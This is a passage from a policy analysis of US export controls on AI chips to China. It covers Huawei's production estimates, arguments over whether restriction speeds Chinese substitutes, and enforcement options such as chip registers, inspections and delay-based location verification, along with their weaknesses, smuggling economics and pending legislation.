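McGuire and IFP judge the controls by scale, and their best evidence is how little Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the totals in H100-equivalents are 880,000 and 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore below 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Huawei is "evidence that the controls are working", not a threat that justifies loosening them.

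McGuire's forecast has held up despite a large error in one of its inputs. He thought Huawei would make about 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. Even under the aggressive assumption, McGuire expected Huawei to produce only about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's current figure.

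Huawei also depended on foreign parts to make that many. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before the controls of December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascends use Chinese-made HBM, and half the total use a slower kind. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling in ten times as much memory as domestic suppliers provided that year would raise it to only about 11 percent.

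All this is direct evidence for the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. It is weaker evidence for the ban on selling finished chips, which the United States could relax while keeping the other controls. IFP argues that Chinese factories can't meet domestic demand, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones. It estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would shrink that estimated lead to between 6.7 times and near parity. The range is wide because it depends on Chinese demand and on whether developers can use the Blackwell's fastest, least precise arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

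The gap between American and Chinese computing power has so far been smaller than IFP's estimate, which assumes no leaks. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's own chips. That is a ratio of about seven to one, over a period when China bought some chips lawfully and smuggled others.

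It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before they took effect, which suggests that China would have a much larger share without them. But Chinese companies have less money to spend. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. McGuire says that Chinese cloud companies invest little mainly because they can't get chips, but low revenue would have held them back to some extent anyway.

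The controls also seem to raise the cost of running models less than the cost of training them. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model runs. Huawei's customers may therefore pay a fair price for running models but still be unable to get enough chips.

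Two developments would count against this reading. The first is Chinese developers training leading models on Chinese chips at full scale. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia. Since then, the Chinese company Meituan has said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. One such model would be a warning, and several from different companies would be strong evidence that the controls no longer limit training.

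The other would be a rising Chinese share of the world's new computing power while the controls stay in force. Even a steady share could leave China with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, not far short of all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025. Nvidia would still be far ahead, which is reassuring about a race between AI companies but not about what the Chinese army could do with 12 million H100-equivalents.

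### Whether restriction speeds Chinese substitutes

Jensen Huang has argued for years that the bigger danger is losing China as a customer. In April 2026 he called conceding its market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He told the Senate that the United States does best when the world builds its AI on American technology. His case also rests on engineers' habits, since those who learn Nvidia's software, CUDA, tend to stay with it, while those who have to use Huawei's will find its faults and help to fix them.

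Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, but it takes this mechanism seriously. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies exposed its weak points by pushing it to its limits. The controls lead Chinese developers to do more of their work on Ascend chips, and these developers may be more willing than American ones to share details of their models with a chipmaker. Epoch AI says this feedback is only beginning and Huawei's software is still years behind.

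Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, announced that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). The claim is plausible, but Nvidia could not compete freely, because the US restricted what it could sell and the Chinese government restricted what Chinese companies could buy.

China's own restrictions are the hardest evidence for any side to explain. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China allowed H200s in case by case after the United States approved their sale, but most of the chips that the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters' sources said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so Beijing was apparently holding back almost as much computing power as smugglers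 had brought in through 2025.

The figure of 600,000 chips needs some caution because it comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If that covered all 600,000, each chip would have sold for only $4,000. Unless the sources exaggerated, most of the chips must have been sold in other quarters or not yet paid for.

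Huang's supporters can argue that years of American controls taught Beijing not to depend on Nvidia. IFP, however, predicted before the sales began that Beijing would keep up demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington did. If so, selling more would not have saved Nvidia's market. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That looks less convincing now, since Washington let China buy the much better H200 and China still kept most of them out. As a result, the H200 policy has so far given China much less computing power than McGuire feared when he modelled exports of three million in 2026.

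Chinese companies, as distinct from their government, still want Nvidia's products. Reuters reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Chinese officials also publicly object to the controls. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry's spokesman accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. But a government can resent a shortage today and still expect its chipmakers to benefit later.

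A bigger difficulty for Huang's argument is that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Memory and manufacturing limit its output, so more customers don't lead to many more chips in the short run. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030. Extra customers do bring Huawei money and experience, which could matter more once China can make its own advanced equipment.

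The cost to American companies is easier to see. Nvidia told analysts in November that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. At the previous quarter's rate, Nvidia is giving up nearly $10 billion in sales a year.

The best test of the substitution argument is in countries outside China where buyers can choose between Nvidia and Huawei. If restriction is making the United States lose its lead, data-centre operators that can get Nvidia chips should start to prefer Huawei's. Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), but HardverFokusz.hu reports that it plans hardly any exports for now. If Huawei's output grows and foreign buyers still choose Nvidia, that would count heavily against Huang's view. If they switch mainly because American licences have become too slow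 or uncertain, he would have a strong case.

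## Choosing checks for chips and cloud services

A regulator can check an AI chip before it is sold, on its way to the buyer, or once it is running, and can also punish or reward people afterwards. The table lists eight checks, roughly in the order a regulator could apply them.

| Check | Legal power | Who pays | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence at sale | Exists for exports but not for sales inside the United States | Exporters, through delay and paperwork | Approved buyers can't produce the chips, or orders move to countries that need no licence |
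| Chip register | BIS would have to extend its record-keeping rules | BIS and chip owners | Two owners report the same serial number, or nobody reports it |
| Inspection after delivery | Exists, but needs the host country's consent | BIS, or exporters if private auditors do it | Sites pass and their chips later turn up in China |
| Location verification | A licence condition or a new law | Chip designers | Chips never answer, or stop answering |
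| Know-your-customer checks | Exists for sellers, and since November 2026 for many cloud rentals | Sellers and cloud providers | A customer that one supplier refused buys from another |
| Liability for sellers and carriers | Exists | Firms that break the rules, and honest firms through compliance costs | Fines fall on shell companies that never pay |
| Rewards for informants | Needs an act of Congress | The violator, if BIS can collect the fine | Many tips and few cases |
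| Pressure on transit countries | Trade agreements and licence rules | The transit country and its firms | Chip imports jump in the country next door |

### Licences and a chip register

A licence requirement lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stop a chip before it leaves, but the agency usually decides from documents. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications for goods of every kind in the calendar year, taking 62 days on average. It carried out 54 checks on buyers before deciding, about one for every 560 applications. A forged end-user certificate therefore has a good chance of getting through if it looks plausible.

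Licensing also does not cover sales inside the United States, such as those to Aivres. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), the analyst Jack Burnham argues that Congress should make sellers investigate such buyers too.

After the sale, BIS knows what a company has received but not what it still has. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a central register of serial numbers and owners. Foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so BIS could extend those duties to other buyers. Covering resales abroad would be harder, because BIS would need help from foreign governments and resellers.

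A register full of false entries is worth little, so the two researchers suggest testing it with random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a tenth of a company's chips have gone, a request for 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

That holds for a company with 1,000 chips or 100,000, so the method is cheap for large fleets, and it should not disrupt them much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips already replaces about 45 a year. The weak point is the embassy, where staff would have to recognise a cheaper chip carrying a genuine chip's serial number.

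### Inspection and the people to do it

BIS completed 1,786 checks after delivery in fiscal year 2025, again for all kinds of goods. The few officers posted at embassies did most of this work. BIS had 12 of them in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Kessler, who runs the agency, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that it had 25 by July 2026. Kessler also said its enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

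| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The budget totals come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* and the other figures from Kessler. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* includes the full $450 million. But Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations More Delays Expected* forecast in June that agencies would run on 2026 funding until at least early December. If so, BIS has had to enforce November's new licence rules on its 2026 budget. The GAO also found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan, so it is hard to say whether 65 officials abroad would be enough.

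More inspectors won't help if they can be fooled. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm while inspectors looked at replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against names submitted in advance. An inspector can also switch the servers on and check a chip's identity cryptographically, a test a replica can't pass.

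Advance notice also weakens an inspection, because an owner who knows the date can borrow servers to show inspectors. Surprise visits are not possible in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes a letter saying that visits to check chipmaking tools there need official permission, can take months to arrange and take place under escort. BIS would presumably meet the same obstacles if it tried to inspect H200s it had licensed for Shanghai.

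Video inspections cost less, and an auditor can guard against a faked feed by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Private auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to inspect less thoroughly.

Even a perfect inspection covers only the sites inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors relied on visits to particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

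### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification limits how far away a chip can be by timing a signal. Advanced Nvidia chips hold a secret cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Because the signal travels both ways, a reply after time *t* puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the signal's speed.

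Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Johor, and a server across the strait in Singapore receives a signed reply after 2 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second:

200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 200 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through ordinary fibre. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, because microwave links and some special fibres come close to it. At that speed, the circle grows to 300 kilometres and the shortest possible reply time from Shenzhen falls to about 17 milliseconds, which still rules Shenzhen out.

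The main source of error is delay unrelated to distance. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a different tracking method, lists the host computer's operating system, drivers and network card, and the route through the internet, as sources of this delay. At fibre speed, each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius. If these sources add 5 milliseconds to the reply from Johor, the radius grows to 700 kilometres and the circle still excludes China. If they add 20 milliseconds, the radius grows to 2,200 kilometres and the circle reaches the Chinese island of Hainan.

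*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest operator can slow a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Delay can therefore only enlarge the circle in which the chip could be. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show where it is. The regulator should require a fast reply and investigate when none comes.

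Timing checks are also less conclusive near China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements from several servers to narrow the area, but near a border the regulator may also need an inspector.

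### Tests, costs and ways around it

In tests on rented chips, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located a B200 to within 79 kilometres and an older V100 to within 298 kilometres. The difference was mainly due to the distance to the nearest reliable server. Errors in the servers' own positions also matter. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) treats a claimed location as impossible only if it breaks the speed-of-light limit by at least 50 kilometres. This margin rises to as much as 300 kilometres where the researchers inferred a facility's position from published records. A regulator that ran its own servers would avoid most of these position errors.

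Researchers have also demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, comes closest to wide deployment. But operators choose whether to install it, and *5G CATS* points out that they can disable or remove it. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing checks that measure communication delays between its chips and its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips. No general US rule yet requires chips to support location verification.

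Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest annual figure is about what four Blackwell servers cost on China's grey market in October.

A smuggler has several ways to beat the check:

- **Stay silent.** A chip in a crate can't answer, and neither can one that its owner never connects to the internet. A landmark server therefore needs a register of the chips it should be hearing from.
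- **Steal the key.** Someone who extracted a chip's key could answer from a cheap computer in Malaysia while the chip ran in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recording each chip's physical peculiarities before sale, which would tie the reply to the hardware itself.
- **Take over a landmark server.** Whoever controls the server can invent the timings, so a regulator should compare results from several.
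- **Rent the chip.** A server in Johor gives a perfectly honest reply while a company in Shanghai trains a model on it. Location verification does nothing about remote access.

### Objections to tracking

Nvidia has campaigned against tracking requirements with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It objects partly because any new code on a chip gives hackers something else to attack, and partly because foreign customers may not trust hardware that the US government can monitor or control.

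Supporters reply that a delay check needs none of the things in the slogan. It doesn't read the customer's data, and it gives a rough distance rather than an address. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that the main bill on the subject explicitly rules out requiring backdoors or kill switches.

That is a good answer about the bill as drafted, but a later law might require chips that won't run without permission, which is very close to having a kill switch. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, plans to propose a law next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and someone would verify the licence before a chip could connect (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review). He already wanted to stop unlicensed chips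 from starting up in 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

Privacy is a smaller problem. A complete log of replies would show how many chips a company runs, where they are and when it switches them on, which its competitors would like to know. The regulator could collect less by recording only whether each chip is inside its permitted region. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also mentions a hardware design with privacy protections, though it predicts that tamper-resistant hardware will need more research.

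The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's development work are better evidence that the method is feasible, although nobody has tested it at scale against determined smugglers.

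China has treated tracking as a threat. It accused Nvidia of putting backdoors into its chips (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025), which Nvidia denied. Transformer raises the possibility that tracking will drive foreign buyers to Huawei. Supporters of the controls may not mind if buyers inside China switch. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf matter more, but Huawei currently has few chips to sell them, so most would probably accept a distance check if the alternative was no Nvidia chips.

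### Knowing the customer and making violations expensive

Location checks don't show who is using a chip, so sellers and cloud providers have to find out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest stricter checks on high-risk buyers, covering their ultimate owners, their directors and the address of the data centre. Software can search company records for links to blacklisted firms, but it won't find owners missing from those records. BIS could also compare sellers' reports with shipping data to find large customers that nobody has investigated.

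For cloud services, an auditor can estimate a customer's total use by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours rented and the share of capacity in use. Billing records provide a second estimate. A customer can avoid attention by renting from several providers, so the two researchers suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

Liability gives firms a reason to do these checks properly. Couriers can be liable even for violations they knew nothing about, as a court ruled in a case involving FedEx. But Nvidia and the server makers are generally liable for a later resale only if they knew that the buyer meant to divert the chips, or chose not to find out. So the firms with the most money are often the hardest to hold responsible for a distant reseller's actions.

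BIS reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* gives the current maximum as twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. Such fines deter companies with assets and a reputation to lose, but they have little effect on a shell company with a rented address, just as threats from Western governments have little effect on a tanker insurer in Moscow.

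### Paying informants and pressing transit countries

Smugglers need people to replace labels, repack servers and forge certificates, and any of these people could report them. A Treasury programme offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected in large money-laundering and sanctions cases. A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would create a similar programme at BIS. If BIS collected the maximum fine on a $10 million shipment, a warehouse worker who reported it could receive $2 million to $6 million.

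But if a shell company never pays its fine, there is no money to share with the informant, so the scheme would attract more tips about large firms than about small brokers. Informants abroad might also need protection from their employers or governments. BIS would also need people to read the tips, and it already has more leads than it can follow.

Only the transit country's government can obtain some of the evidence, because its customs officers can open shipments. BIS says several new trade agreements oblige America's partners to align their export controls with American ones and to cooperate on enforcement. The November 2026 rule reinforces this by threatening new licence requirements. C4ADS also calls for sustained coordination with governments in the region. Pressure on one country may only move the trade elsewhere, as when Malaysia's and Thailand's sales to Russia rose after the warning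 to Indian banks, so the United States should watch chip imports across the whole region.

### The smuggler's break-even

A simple calculation shows how often the authorities would have to catch a smuggler to make the business unprofitable. Suppose the smuggler pays 1 for a chip and resells it in China for 1 + *m*, where *m* is the premium. With probability *q*, the authorities seize the chip, and the smuggler loses what it cost and pays a penalty *f*, measured as a share of that cost. The average profit is:

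(1 − *q*)*m* − *q*(1 + *f*)

This is positive when *q* is below *m*/(1 + *m* + *f*). Grey-market premiums have often been between 50 and 100 percent. The table uses a penalty of twice the cost, which is close to the legal maximum.

| Resale premium | Break-even chance of seizure, no penalty | With a penalty of twice the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

At a 100 percent premium and with no penalty, the authorities would have to seize half of all shipments. The penalty cuts that to a quarter, and raising fines costs a regulator less than doubling its inspections. But the penalty only deters people who would have to pay it, so the "no penalty" column applies to a shell company with no assets.

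The actual seizure rate seems far below any of these levels. The $12.2 million shipment that Malaysia stopped was less than half a percent of the unexplained gap in its server trade with China. If the chance of seizure were 0.5 percent, a premium of about 1.5 percent would cover the risk even with the full penalty. Actual premiums are much larger, so they must also reflect other things, such as brokers' fees, borrowing costs, fear of prison and scarcity.

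The model leaves most of these out, and some of them change the answer:

- **Prison.** The Supermicro defendants face up to 20 years, which no resale premium on one shipment is likely to offset for a cautious person.
- **Repetition.** A smuggler with a 10 percent risk on each shipment has only a 35 percent chance of completing ten (0.9¹⁰). One arrest can also expose all the earlier shipments.
- **Prices that respond.** If officers seize more chips, the price in China rises and attracts new smugglers. At a premium of 200 percent, smuggling pays until the authorities seize 40 percent of shipments, even with the penalty.
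- **Buyers who don't need a profit.** A weapons laboratory may pay whatever the chips cost.

For these reasons, a control can fail to make smuggling unprofitable and still reduce how many chips China gets for its money.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Several bills would strengthen these checks, but the main ones had not become law by 5 December.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
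|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted | The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March, and it was under negotiation for the annual defence bill in November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Write the limits on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months | McGuire expects Congress to pass it by the end of the year |
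| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and seek matching rules from allies | McGuire expects this to pass by the end of the year too |
| SCALE Act | Tie limits on chip sales to what China can make for itself | The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends it |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear power over cloud access | The House has passed it, but the Senate has not |

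The Chip Security Act may do less than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's text, which lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including location checks by signal delay and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, rightly notes that periodic audits need not be unannounced. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. If the act passes this month with that deadline, exporters could keep shipping chips without any such mechanism until late 2027.

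The AI Overwatch Act addresses a different weakness, which is that a president can quickly relax a BIS policy, as happened with the H200. A statute would make that harder for Blackwell chips.

### A checklist for assessing a proposed control

1. State the aim and choose a result that would count as failure. "Keep chips from the Chinese army" can fail with 50 chips, while "keep China's total computing power low" can survive the loss of many thousands.
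2. List every way to get the same benefit, including buying inside the United States, using a foreign subsidiary and renting.
3. At each point on those routes, find out whether the law forbids stopping the traffic, nobody there has jurisdiction, or a government has simply chosen to leave it open.
4. Identify who will see the evidence of a violation first. Ask whether they have a duty to act and how much money they lose if they do.
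5. Work out the cheapest way to evade the control. Check whether it leaves the evader worse off, for example with fewer chips, higher prices or a landlord who can close the account.
6. Estimate the premium, the penalty that a smuggler would really pay and the chance of getting caught, then compare them with the break-even table.
7. Count the inspectors and divide the number of sites by the visits they can make in a year. If each site would wait ten years for a visit, look for a check that firms or machines can do.
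8. Choose a measure of failure that doesn't depend on seizures, which may rise because smuggling has grown or because officers are working harder. Prices in China, gaps in trade records and chips that stop answering are better.
9. Decide in advance what follows a failed check. An unanswered signal should lead to a visit, and a failed visit to a halt in new deliveries.
10. Add up what the control costs honest customers, how China could retaliate and whether the government would keep the control in place if it did.
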